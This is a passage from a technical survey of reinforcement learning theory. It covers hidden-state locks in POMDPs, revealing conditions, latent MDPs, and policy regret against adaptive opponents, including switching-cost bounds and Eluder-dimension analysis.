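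The two kinds of help work in combination. Suppose the best achievable future reward depends only on the current observation and action, and the learner has N candidate functions for it, including the correct one. If the transitions are deterministic and there are at most S states per step, then order

S × K² × H⁶ × (ln N)/ε³

episodes are enough, up to further logarithmic factors. The lock doesn't meet this condition, because its good and bad states look the same but lead to different rewards.

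*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) shows that a learner can face the same lock even when it sees the game's full state, if the opponent remembers the history.

### Observations that vary but do not help

The observations in a lock need not be constant. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) uses two good states and two bad ones. A correct action in a good state leads to a random good state, and a wrong action leads to a random bad state. Before the last step, the observation shows whether the state is the first or the second of its kind, but not whether it is good or bad. All sequences of these observations are therefore equally likely, whatever the learner does. Only the last observation shows whether the state is good, and the reward is 1 if it is.

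The action at the last step has no effect here, so the lock is a bandit with K^(H−1) arms. A learner needs on the order of K^(H−1) episodes to find a policy within ¼ of the best with probability ½.

This lock has two observations for four states, but it would be just as hard with more observations than states. Jin and colleagues show this by replacing the second observation with four variants, one of which appears at random, for a total of five observations.

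K^H is also roughly the worst case for any POMDP. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2005 result that K^H/ε² episodes, times a polynomial in S, O and H, are always enough. The much larger number of history-dependent policies doesn't appear in this bound.

### A hidden type of patient

Hidden information can also stay fixed for a whole episode. In a latent MDP, one of L MDPs with the same states and actions is drawn at random at the start of each episode. The learner sees the states and rewards but not which MDP is active. If it knew all L MDPs, it could use Bayes' rule to track the probability b(m) that MDP m is active. After every step, it would multiply each b(m) by the probability of the new state and reward under MDP m, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

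Learning the models is much harder. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner may need on the order of (SK)^L episodes to find even an approximately optimal policy. This is true even if each model is deterministic.

A small example shows why the number of models can appear in the exponent. A clinic treats three equally common types of patient, A, B and C, over two visits. At each visit one drug is right, but the clinic doesn't know which. Only type C patients can recover, and they do if they stay until the end.

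| Visit | Right drug | Wrong drug |
|---|---|---|
| First | type A drops out | type C drops out |
| Second | type B drops out | types A and C drop out |

Whatever the clinic prescribes, exactly one type drops out after the first visit, and one of the two remaining types drops out after the second. The clinic therefore cannot learn anything about the drugs from the number of dropouts. Only the correct sequence leads to recoveries.

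The scheme extends to L types and L − 1 visits. At visit t, the right drug makes type t drop out. A wrong drug makes types 1 to t − 1 and the last type drop out, exactly one of which is still present. The clinic has to find one sequence of drugs among K^(L−1). Only one patient in L stays to the end, so testing a sequence takes about L patients. With 21 types and two drugs, there are again 2²⁰ sequences, and the clinic can test fewer than 50,000 of them on a million patients. If it also has to choose among S wards at each visit, and only one combination of ward and drug is right, SK replaces K.

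The bound of Kwon and colleagues is moderate when there are few models. With ten states and two actions, (SK)^L is 8,000 for three models but about 10¹³ for ten. A learner that gives up on identifying the model can still earn at least 1/L of what the best policy earns by following a memoryless policy that is optimal for the most rewarding model.

Learning also becomes easier if the models differ enough for the learner to recognise the active one during an episode. Earlier methods needed episodes of at least SK steps, so that the learner could visit every combination of state and action several times. The algorithm of Kwon and colleagues needs episodes whose length grows only as a power of ln(LSK). It then has sublinear regret if it starts from a good estimate of the models. The learner can obtain such an estimate under further conditions on the observable data.

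### Observations that reveal the state

The locks are hard because the observations don't distinguish good states from bad ones. Jin and colleagues exclude this with what researchers now call a revealing condition. For each step, write the probabilities of the observations as a matrix 𝕆 with one column per state. For the doctor's test, it is:

| | Active | Dormant |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.3 |
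| Negative | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The single-step revealing condition requires that for some α > 0,

‖𝕆x‖ ≥ α‖x‖

for every list x of S numbers, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The largest α for which this holds is the matrix's smallest singular value. If x is the difference between two beliefs about the hidden state, the condition says that the two beliefs predict noticeably different observations. For the doctor's test, α = 0.4. In general, a test that is right with probability ½ + γ in both states has α = 2γ. In the lock of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, α = 0.

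The condition requires more than a different distribution of observations in each state. Suppose a test is positive with probability 0.3 in the first state, 0.5 in the second and 0.7 in the third. An even mixture of the first and third states then gives a positive result with the same probability as the second. The condition rules out such cases, and it can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as states.

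Such mixtures don't arise if the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, because the same actions always lead to the same state. Jin and colleagues show that pairwise differences are then enough, and their algorithm for this case also runs in polynomial time.

With a revealing observation, the learner can find the correct actions in the noiseless lock one at a time. Suppose it sees the doctor's test after every action, with "good" and "bad" in place of "active" and "dormant". It tries one of the two actions at step 1 in 100 episodes and checks whether most of the tests that follow indicate the good state. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong with probability below 1 in 1,000. The learner then fixes the first action and moves on to the second. After 2,000 episodes, it knows the whole sequence with probability above 99 per cent.

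Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, prove that under this condition regret can be kept to at most

√T × (a polynomial in S, K, O, H and 1/α),

up to logarithmic factors in T. Their algorithm keeps every α-revealing model that explains the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. In each episode, it picks the model that promises the highest reward and plays the policy that is best for that model. If the model predicts the observations under this policy correctly, it also predicts the reward correctly, and the learner loses nothing. If it predicts them badly, its fit gets worse as data accumulate, and the algorithm eventually discards it.

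The number of policies doesn't appear in the bound because the learner estimates a model instead of comparing policies. A model has about H(S²K + SO) parameters. With two states, two actions, two observations and 20 steps, that is 240 parameters, compared with 2^2,097,150 policies. The bound counts only episodes, not computing time, which can be exponential in the number of parameters.

The regret must grow as the observations become less informative. Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

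√(S × √O × K × H × T)/α

for α up to 1/(5H), as long as this is smaller than T and than another term that is exponential in H. They also prove an upper bound of order √(S²O²KH³T)/α, up to logarithms, when O is at least of order SK. Both bounds double when α is halved. (They measure α in a slightly different norm.) The factor √O in the lower bound means that a large number of possible observations makes learning harder even if there are few states.

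### When the revealing actions pay badly

Some states become distinguishable only after several steps. For example, a routine visit may reveal nothing about an infection, while a biopsy would reveal its state at the next visit. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the condition to m consecutive observations. Their matrix still has one column per state, but each row stands for a sequence of m − 1 actions and a sequence of m observations. Each entry is the probability of those observations if the learner starts in that state and takes those actions. The m-step revealing condition again requires the matrix's smallest singular value to be at least α. It can hold when there are more states than observations, and a single revealing sequence of actions can be enough to satisfy it.

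The algorithm of Liu and colleagues learns under this condition by following its chosen policy for part of an episode and then acting at random. It finds a policy within ε of the best in a number of episodes polynomial in S, O, H, 1/α and K^m, divided by ε². A factor of K^(m−1) is unavoidable, because a lock of about m steps can satisfy the condition.

The random actions reduce the reward, so the learner has to explore first and then commit to a policy, which gives regret of order T^(2/3). Chen and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this exponent without a factor exponential in H. The condition allows the revealing actions to differ from those with high reward, and the learner then has to give up reward to get information, as in the label game.

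Their hard problem for m = 2 has three parts:

1. The learner first moves through a visible tree to one of about S leaves. At one particular leaf and step, one action leads with probability ε to the good state of a hidden lock. All other choices lead to its bad state.
2. Inside the lock, the learner sees nothing and must enter a password to keep a good state good. Only a good state at the end gives a high reward.
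3. At any step in the lock, the learner can instead take a known revealing action, which is never part of the password. It then sees one of about O symbols, and earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

If the lock was in its bad state, all symbols are equally likely. If it was in its good state, the symbols form pairs, and one symbol in each pair is slightly more likely than the other, but the learner doesn't know which. Detecting this difference is like testing whether a die with O faces is fair, which takes on the order of √O/δ² rolls for a total deviation of δ. Here δ is about αε, because even the right entrance leads to the good state with probability only ε.

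There are on the order of SKH combinations of leaf, action and step to check, so the learner needs about SKH√O/(α²ε²) episodes with the revealing action. Each costs a fixed amount of reward, while failing to find the right entrance costs about ε per episode. Balancing the two gives a regret of order (SKH√O/α²)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With longer revealing sequences and several revealing actions, Chen and colleagues obtain, for every m ≥ 2, a lower bound of

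(c/m) × min{ (S√O × K^m × H/α²)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), √(S × K^(H/2) × H × T), T },

where c is a constant.

The second term allows for learners that ignore the revealing actions and try passwords as if they were arms. Their regret grows only as √T, but with a factor that is exponential in H. For m = 2 and α = 0.1, the smallest case the theorem covers has eight states, eight observations, three actions and 28 steps. Without the constant c/m, the first term is about 83 × T^(2/3) in this case. It falls below T after about 570,000 episodes, and the second term becomes smaller than the first only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ episodes. In the label game, by contrast, the rate is T^(2/3) at every horizon, because a guess never reveals anything.

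Chen and colleagues ask whether regret of order √T would be possible again if every sequence of m − 1 actions had to reveal something about the state. A theorem in Arora's *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) suggests that it would. The theorem is about games with an opponent, but it also covers POMDPs, since a game becomes a POMDP when the opponent always plays the same way. It assumes that, whatever policy the learner follows, any two candidate models that differ in the situations the learner meets also differ noticeably in the next few observations. Under this assumption, regret is of order √T, up to logarithms. The hard problem of Chen and colleagues violates the assumption, because a learner that never takes the revealing action sees nothing inside the lock.

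This does not fully settle the question, because Arora compares the predictions of different models, while the revealing condition compares states within one model. The theorem also requires every possible record of an episode to have at least a minimum probability in every model, which rules out fully deterministic locks.

### Seeing the state after the episode

Now suppose the clinic tests stored blood after each patient's last visit and learns the state of the infection at every visit. The doctor must still choose drugs without this information, and the best policy still depends on the whole history. But the lock is now easy to learn, because the learner can see from the record at which step the state turned bad. With two actions and no noise, the learner again has at most 20 failed episodes. Seeing only the final state would not help, because the learner can already infer it from the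 reward.

For a general POMDP, the learner can count how often each action led from one state to another, and how often each state produced each observation. It then plays the policy that promises the most reward in any model consistent with these counts. The promise can be wrong only if the estimates are wrong for states and actions that the policy actually meets, and every visit improves those estimates. After n visits, the errors are of order √(S/n) for the transitions and √(O/n) for the observations. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, adding up these errors gives a regret of at most order

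H × (S√K + √(SO)) × √T,

up to logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't contain α, so it holds even if the observations reveal nothing during the episode. For two states, observations and actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, it is about 97,000 without constants and logarithms. The learner competes with the same 2^2,097,150 policies as before and has the same information whenever it acts. The exponential factor disappears because the learner can now tell which action caused a failure.

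The same is true of latent MDPs. In the example with three types, if a type C patient dropped out after the first visit, a clinic that learns each patient's type afterwards would know that the first drug was wrong. Kwon and colleagues show that a learner that can identify the active model after each episode soon does as well as a planning method given the true models. They compare it with a planning method instead of the best policy because computing the best policy can be intractable even when all the models are known.

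A simulator may also reveal the hidden state during training, although the finished policy has to work without it. The learner can then estimate the model from the same counts, and the number of training episodes needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε². Imitating an expert who sees the state is less reliable. A doctor who knows whether the infection is active has no reason to order a biopsy, so a policy that copies this doctor will never order one either.

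## Opponents who react to the learner's policy

The hidden infections and locks followed the same rules whichever policy the learner favoured. A business rival may instead watch the learner and adjust. The learner then has to find out how well each policy does once the rival has responded to it.

### Zero regret and a large loss

Suppose two shops each charge a high or a low price every day. The learner runs one of them and earns the following daily profit:

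| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Learner charges high | 0.6 | 0 |
| Learner charges low | 1 | 0.2 |

The rival starts with the high price and then each day copies the learner's price from the day before. If the learner always charges the low price, it earns 0.2 a day from the second day on. Its ordinary regret is zero, because the high price would have earned less against the prices the rival actually charged. But if the learner had always charged the high price, the rival would have done so too, and the learner would have earned 0.6 a day, or about 400,000 more over a million days.

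Policy regret includes this loss. Let xₜ(i₁, …, iₜ) be the reward in round t if the learner has played policies i₁ to iₜ. Policy regret is

maxᵢ Σₜ xₜ(i, …, i) − Σₜ xₜ(i₁, …, iₜ).

The first sum in ordinary regret uses xₜ(i₁, …, iₜ₋₁, i), the reward for switching to policy i only in round t. The two definitions agree against an oblivious adversary.

In the shop example, no learner can keep both kinds of regret low. Each day at the high price adds at least 0.2 to ordinary regret, so a learner with low ordinary regret must charge the low price on almost all days, which makes a profit of close to 0.2 a day. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can keep its ordinary regret low by provoking reactions that make every alternative look bad.

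No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. For example, suppose the opponent looks only at the learner's first action. If it is the action the learner was least likely to choose, all later rewards are 1. Otherwise they are all 0. With 100 policies, the learner chooses that action with probability at most 1 per cent, so its expected policy regret over a million rounds is at least about 990,000. Its ordinary regret is zero, because every action earns the same reward in each round after the first.

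### Playing in blocks

Learning is possible if the opponent has a memory of length m, meaning that rewards depend only on the learner's current action and the previous m actions. The rival shop has a memory of length one. Arora and colleagues convert any ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret by dividing the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds. The learner plays the same policy throughout a block, then gives the algorithm the block's average reward as the reward for a single round.

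Only the first m rounds of a block still reflect the previous policy. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is therefore at most

τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

With R(J) = √(NJ), the first term is √(NTτ). For 100 policies, a million rounds and m = 1, blocks of about 22 rounds make the first two terms roughly equal, at about 46,000 each. For a fixed memory, the policy regret is of order N^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The learner doesn't need to know m.

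### Switching costs

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) shows that the exponent ⅔ is unavoidable even when the opponent reacts in a very simple way. An oblivious adversary sets the losses, and the learner incurs an additional loss of 1 whenever it changes its policy. Together these amount to an opponent with a memory of length one. The best fixed policy never incurs the additional loss.

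If the losses were independent from round to round, the switching cost would hardly matter, because the learner could test each policy in one long stretch and switch only N − 1 times. But suppose a clinic's patients are sicker in some months than in others. The clinic then can't compare one rule's results in March with another's in June, because the difference may be due to the patients.

Dekel and colleagues use a random drift of this kind that affects all policies equally. The best policy's loss is lower than the others' by ε in every round. A learner that stays with one policy sees the drift but can't tell whether the loss includes the advantage ε. It gets evidence only from the change in loss when it switches to or from the best policy. If the drift changes by about σ between the rounds the learner compares, one such switch contributes about ε²/(2σ²) to the KL divergence.

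With σ held constant, the learner needs on the order of N/ε² switches to find the best policy, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. If it doesn't find the policy, it loses about εT. The two losses are equal at ε = (N/T)^(1/3), where both are N^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The label game led to the same exponent because each question to the user also added a fixed amount to the loss.

An ordinary random walk with constant σ would soon leave the range from 0 to 1, and one with very small steps wouldn't hide the gap. An earlier proof by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Ofer Dekel and Ohad Shamir therefore let losses grow without a fixed bound. Dekel and colleagues solved the problem with a multi-scale random walk, in which the drift in round t is the drift from an earlier round plus a random step. They find the earlier round by writing t in binary and changing its last 1 to a 0. Round 180 is 10110100 in binary, so its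 drift builds on that of round 176, which builds on round 160, then 128, and finally 0.

In a million rounds, no drift value is the sum of more than 20 steps, so the losses stay in range if the steps are moderately small. A single switch also affects at most 20 of the comparisons between a round and the one it builds on, which limits the evidence from each switch. The resulting lower bound is

N^(1/3) × T^(2/3)/(100 log₂ T).

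For 100 policies and a million rounds, this bound is only 23. The lower bound for ordinary bandits still applies and gives 2,450, so the new bound is weaker here and matters only for its growth rate.

With full information, the learner can compare policies without switching between them, and known algorithms keep regret to order √(T log N) even with switching costs. Dekel and colleagues show that an adversary can force any bandit algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T, such as Exp3, to switch policies in a number of rounds proportional to T, up to logarithmic factors.

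### More information from each switch

For thirteen years, the best upper and lower bounds for switching costs differed by a factor of log T. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, closed this gap by proving that the minimax regret is

Θ( min{ T, N^(1/3) × T^(2/3)/log^(2/3)(2 + T/N) } ).

Playing a single policy in each block is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's learner instead picks two candidate policies for a block and switches between them at a random time. It compares their average losses over the last round before the switch and the first round after it, then over two rounds on each side, then four, and so on. It weights these comparisons equally, so the rounds nearest the switch have the most influence, and the drift has had little time to distort the losses in those rounds.

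Staying with the same policies for a whole block also makes the errors in different rounds add up. To offset this, the learner sometimes makes a short detour to another policy, and does so more often after a large loss. If large losses tend to persist, the detours reduce the learner's loss enough to cancel the added error. Each block contains at most four switches.

The power of the logarithm comes from the same balance as before. In Gan's version of the multi-scale walk, a switch can provide evidence of order ε² log²(T/N), so about N/(ε² log²(T/N)) switches are enough. Setting that number equal to εT gives the new rate. Ignoring constants, this rate is about 10,600 for 100 policies and a million rounds, compared with 46,400 for simple blocks. However, the proved upper bound has a constant of 310, so for 100 policies it falls below the trivial bound T only when T exceeds about 20 million.

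### Games that simulate hidden states

An opponent can make learning hard even if it doesn't adapt to the learner between episodes. In a Markov game, both players see the state and act at each step, and the next state depends on both actions. Liu and colleagues use ordinary regret in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* and show that such a game can simulate any POMDP.

In the simulation of the doctor who sees test results but not the infection, each visit starts in a state that records the latest test result. The doctor picks a drug, and the next state records both the result and the drug. The opponent then chooses the next test result. It remembers the whole episode and draws each result with the probability that result would have in the POMDP, given all earlier results and drugs. With two possible results and two drugs, the game has only six states, and 20 visits take 40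 steps.

The learner sees the full state of the game and every action of the opponent, but doesn't know the opponent's policy, which contains everything that was hidden in the POMDP. Simulating a combination lock therefore gives a lower bound on regret of order min{T, 2^H}, even though the game has a constant number of states and actions. The bound holds even if the learner is compared only with policies that depend on just the current state and step.

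An opponent that uses only memoryless policies can be almost as difficult. If it picks one of H such policies at random for each episode, it can simulate a latent MDP, and the regret lower bound is of order min{T, 2^H}/H.

### When the opponent reveals its policy

Now suppose the opponent shows its complete policy after each episode. The learner can then calculate what each of its N policies would have earned against that policy, using its current estimate of how the game moves between states. This is close to full information, and Liu and colleagues again use exponential weights. If the opponent has B actions, the regret is at most of order

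H√(T ln N) + H²S√(KBT),

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the price of learning the transitions. The opponent's policies can depend on the history and can change arbitrarily between episodes.

The number of policies still matters if it is extremely large. In another example by Liu and colleagues, both players have two actions per step, and the learner gets a reward of 1 if their actions match at the last step. The opponent chooses all its actions by fair coin flips before each episode, so no learner can expect to win more than half the time. But a history-dependent policy can choose its last action based on the sequence of the opponent's earlier actions. With 40 steps, there are about 550 billion possible sequences, so hardly any will repeat in a million episodes. In hindsight, some policy would therefore have matched the opponent's last action in almost every episode, and regret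 is about 500,000.

This is an extreme case of the luckiest of N fair coins. The learner hasn't missed anything it could have learned, and revealing the opponent's policy doesn't help because the next episode uses new coin flips. If the opponent instead uses only M different policies, Liu and colleagues' algorithm can compete with all history-dependent policies, with regret of order √T times a factor that grows at most linearly in M. The best policy in hindsight is then a best response to some mixture of the M policies, which leaves far fewer candidates to compare.

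These are bounds on the number of episodes. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves sublinear regret in all such games. This is true even if the learner knows the game, and the opponent picks from a small known set of memoryless policies and reveals its choice.

### One arm for each policy

Seeing the opponent's policy is less useful when the aim is low policy regret. Suppose a government tries a new tax policy each year, and firms choose where to locate after seeing it. The government could observe exactly how firms responded to this year's tax and still not know how they would have responded to a different one.

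*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies policy regret in Markov games where the opponent can respond to the learner's current policy as well as earlier ones. If the opponent's reaction depends only on the current policy and follows a fixed rule, each policy has a fixed expected reward, so the learner can treat the N policies as arms of an ordinary bandit. Because the total reward in an episode can be as high as H, the policy regret is of order H√(NT).

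Their Theorem 3 gives a lower bound of order min{T, N}. In the game used to prove it, the states follow the same sequence whatever the players do, and only the opponent's last action affects the reward. The opponent responds to one particular policy with an action that gives a reward of 1, and to all others with an action that gives 0. Two policies that differ in a single state can provoke opposite reactions, so the learner can't use one policy's failure to predict how the next will do, and can only try them in turn. Revealing the opponent's policy after each episode doesn't help, because it only confirms the reaction the learner has just seen.

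With 2²⁰ policies and a million episodes, the learner faces the same problem as in the noiseless combination lock. But with 100 policies, it finds the good one after at most 99 failures and has no further regret. The lower bound therefore stays of order 100 at every horizon, whereas √(NT) is 10,000 at a million episodes. Theorem 3 shows that regret must grow polynomially with N against arbitrary reactions, but not that it must grow as √(NT) when T is much larger than N.

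A small change to the game gives a lower bound of order √(NT). The opponent now plays the rewarding action with probability ½ + Δ against one policy and ½ against all others, and the learner sees only the opponent's actions. Each episode then gives the learner one coin flip for the policy it chose, as in the bandit problem used to prove the √(NT) bound. If the opponent revealed its probabilities, one trial per policy would again be enough to find the best one.

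### Opponents that react consistently

Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this search by assuming that the opponent is consistent, which means that if two of the learner's policies prescribe the same behaviour in some state at some step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. For an opponent with a longer memory, the requirement applies to sequences of recent policies.

A learner with deterministic policies then has to learn only one response for each combination of step, state and action. With ten states, five steps and two actions, that is 100 responses, compared with 2⁵⁰ policies. The learner records the opponent's actions and keeps the set of response probabilities that fit them well. It then plays the policy with the highest reward under the most favourable plausible responses and transitions. For an opponent that reacts only to the current policy, the main term in the regret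 bound is of order

H²√(SKBT ln N),

up to logarithmic factors. A further term depends on how many different response distributions are possible. The logarithm of N appears because the estimates have to be accurate for all N policies at once.

| Opponent | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | at least of order T |
| Fixed but arbitrary reaction to the current policy | at least of order min{T, N}, at most of order H√(NT) |
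| Fixed and consistent reaction to the current policy | of order √(T ln N), times a polynomial in H, S, K and B |

Nguyen-Tang and Arora's definition of consistent behavior excludes many opponents that plan ahead, although they argue that self-interested opponents should behave consistently. A chess player may avoid trading queens with someone strong in endgames but not with someone weaker, even if both would make the same move in the current position. The best response at one step can therefore depend on the learner's policy at later steps. The regret bounds allow for small inconsistencies, but when the opponent has a longer memory, these add a term proportional to T.

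A longer memory also makes frequent policy changes harmful to the learner, because the opponent's behaviour reflects a mixture of old and new policies for up to m − 1 episodes after each change. For this case, the paper uses an algorithm that changes policy rarely and still has regret of order √T. However, the bound grows as the rarest reachable combination of state, action and step becomes less likely, and the paper leaves open whether this dependence is necessary.

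### Hidden states and reactions in the same game

Arora's 2026 paper on partially observable Markov games combines hidden states with a reacting opponent. Each player sees only its own observations. At the start of each episode, the opponent chooses its policy by applying a fixed rule to the learner's last m policies, including the current one.

Besides revealing observations, Arora assumes that the opponent's reaction is smooth, meaning that the opponent reacts similarly to two learner policies that look similar based on what it can observe. A counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang (2025) shows that without some condition of this kind, sublinear policy regret can be impossible even with revealing observations and a fixed reaction rule.

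The learner's model has one part for the world and one for the opponent. The world part predicts what would happen after each possible action of the opponent, and the opponent part gives the probabilities of those actions. Like the algorithm of Liu, Chung and colleagues for POMDPs, Arora's relies on the most promising of the models that fit the data well. It works in epochs:

1. It picks this model and the policy that is best for it.
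2. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes and ignores the data, so that the opponent's reaction can settle.
3. It continues with the same policy for at most 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes in successive epochs, but ends an epoch early if the new data contradict the chosen model.

Over a million episodes, only about 20 epochs can reach their full length. Early stopping is essential because the algorithm selects optimistic models and may otherwise keep using one that is badly wrong. In an example from Arora that satisfies all the assumptions, a fixed schedule leads to policy regret of at least T/4.

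The opponent's memory can also fade gradually. If each episode multiplies the weight of old policies by 0.9, a settling period of about 145 episodes is long enough for a million-episode run.

### Counting surprises instead of policies

The regret bound for this algorithm depends on the Eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013. It measures how many times the learner can try a policy and find that a model that had predicted well until then is wrong.

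For each candidate model, let f(π) be its prediction error when the learner plays policy π. Fix an error level a. A new policy π depends on the policies tried before it if every model whose squared errors on those policies add up to at most a² also has f(π) ≤ a. The old data then guarantee a good prediction for π. The Eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which none depends on its predecessors in this sense. (The formal definition allows any one error level above a chosen minimum for the whole sequence.)

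Suppose a city has 100 routes whose travel times are unrelated. A model can be right about 99 of them and wrong about the last, so the dimension is about 100. If every travel time were instead a weighted sum of five known features, such as distance and the number of traffic lights, the travel times of a few well-chosen routes would be enough to predict the rest. The dimension would then be of order five, up to logarithms, even with a million routes.

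Arora defines d_E as the sum of two dimensions, one for errors about the world and one for errors about the opponent's reactions. For finite games where the players use only a few recent observations, d_E is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, times a factor exponential in the number of observations used. Suppose there are two states and 20 steps, each player has two actions and two possible observations, and both players use only their current observation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the world's part of the bound is then about 1,280, while the learner has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) deterministic policies.

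The policy regret is at most of order

H√(Hβ × d_E × T) + mH log T,

up to logarithmic factors. Here β is the amount by which a model's log-likelihood may fall short of the best model's before the algorithm discards it. It grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models and with the opponent's memory.

The √T comes from a limit on squared errors. Let qⱼ be the chosen model's prediction error in epoch j, and nⱼ the number of episodes in that epoch in which the learner collects data. The model predicts at least as much reward as the best policy earns, so the regret per episode is at most about Hqⱼ. Evidence against the model accumulates at a rate proportional to qⱼ², so the epoch ends before nⱼqⱼ² greatly exceeds Hβ. The Eluder dimension d_E limits how often such errors can recur, which keeps the sum of nⱼqⱼ² over all epochs to about d_E × Hβ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,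 the sum of nⱼqⱼ is then at most about √(T × d_E × Hβ).

### A lower bound with nothing hidden

Arora's lower bound of order √(d_E × T) uses a much simpler game. Each episode has two steps. The learner first chooses one of d routes, each leading to a different state, and then sees the route's number and a reward of 0 or 1. The reward is 1 with probability ½ + Δ on the best route and ½ on the others, where Δ = c√(d/T) for a small constant c. The opponent has only one action.

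Since the opponent can't react, policy regret equals ordinary regret. The game is an ordinary bandit with N = d, so the lower bound is of order √(dT). The Eluder dimension of the class is of order d, because evidence about one route gives no information about the others.

The observations fully reveal the state, so all the regret comes from searching for the best policy. Like other bounds from embedded bandits, this one doesn't measure how much hidden states or an opponent's reactions add to the regret.

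The two bounds grow at the same rate in T, and both contain √d_E. The upper bound also has factors for the number of steps, the opponent's memory, the size of the model class and how much the observations reveal. Arora leaves the right dependence on H and m open. Chen and colleagues' lower bound for POMDPs doubles when the observations become half as revealing, which suggests that some dependence on how much they reveal is unavoidable.

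The factor β matters even in the game with d routes. A model of this game has d unknown success rates, so β is of order d, up to logarithms. The upper bound is then of order d√T, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √d, or ten for 100 routes. An ordinary bandit algorithm would do better here.

### Fixed reactions and drifting losses

Arora's regret of order √T is consistent with the T^(2/3) lower bound for switching costs, even though both problems involve an opponent with bounded memory. Arora's opponent always follows the same reaction rule, and the world doesn't change between episodes. Once the learner has played a policy for m episodes, the policy's expected reward therefore doesn't depend on when it is played. This lets the learner compare results from long stretches far apart in time, so it needs few switches.

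The same is true of a bandit with switching costs if the losses are independent and their means stay fixed. The learner can test the policies in phases of doubling length and discard those that are clearly worse. A million rounds contain at most 20 such phases, so 100 policies require at most about 2,000 switches, whose total cost is well below √(NT) = 10,000.

In the construction of Dekel and colleagues, the switching cost is constant, like the reaction rule in Arora's model, but the losses drift. Old observations of one policy are then useless for judging another, so the learner has to keep switching between policies to compare them, and each switch adds to its loss. If Arora's model allowed the rewards to drift in this way, it would include bandits with switching costs, and the T^(2/3) lower bound would apply.
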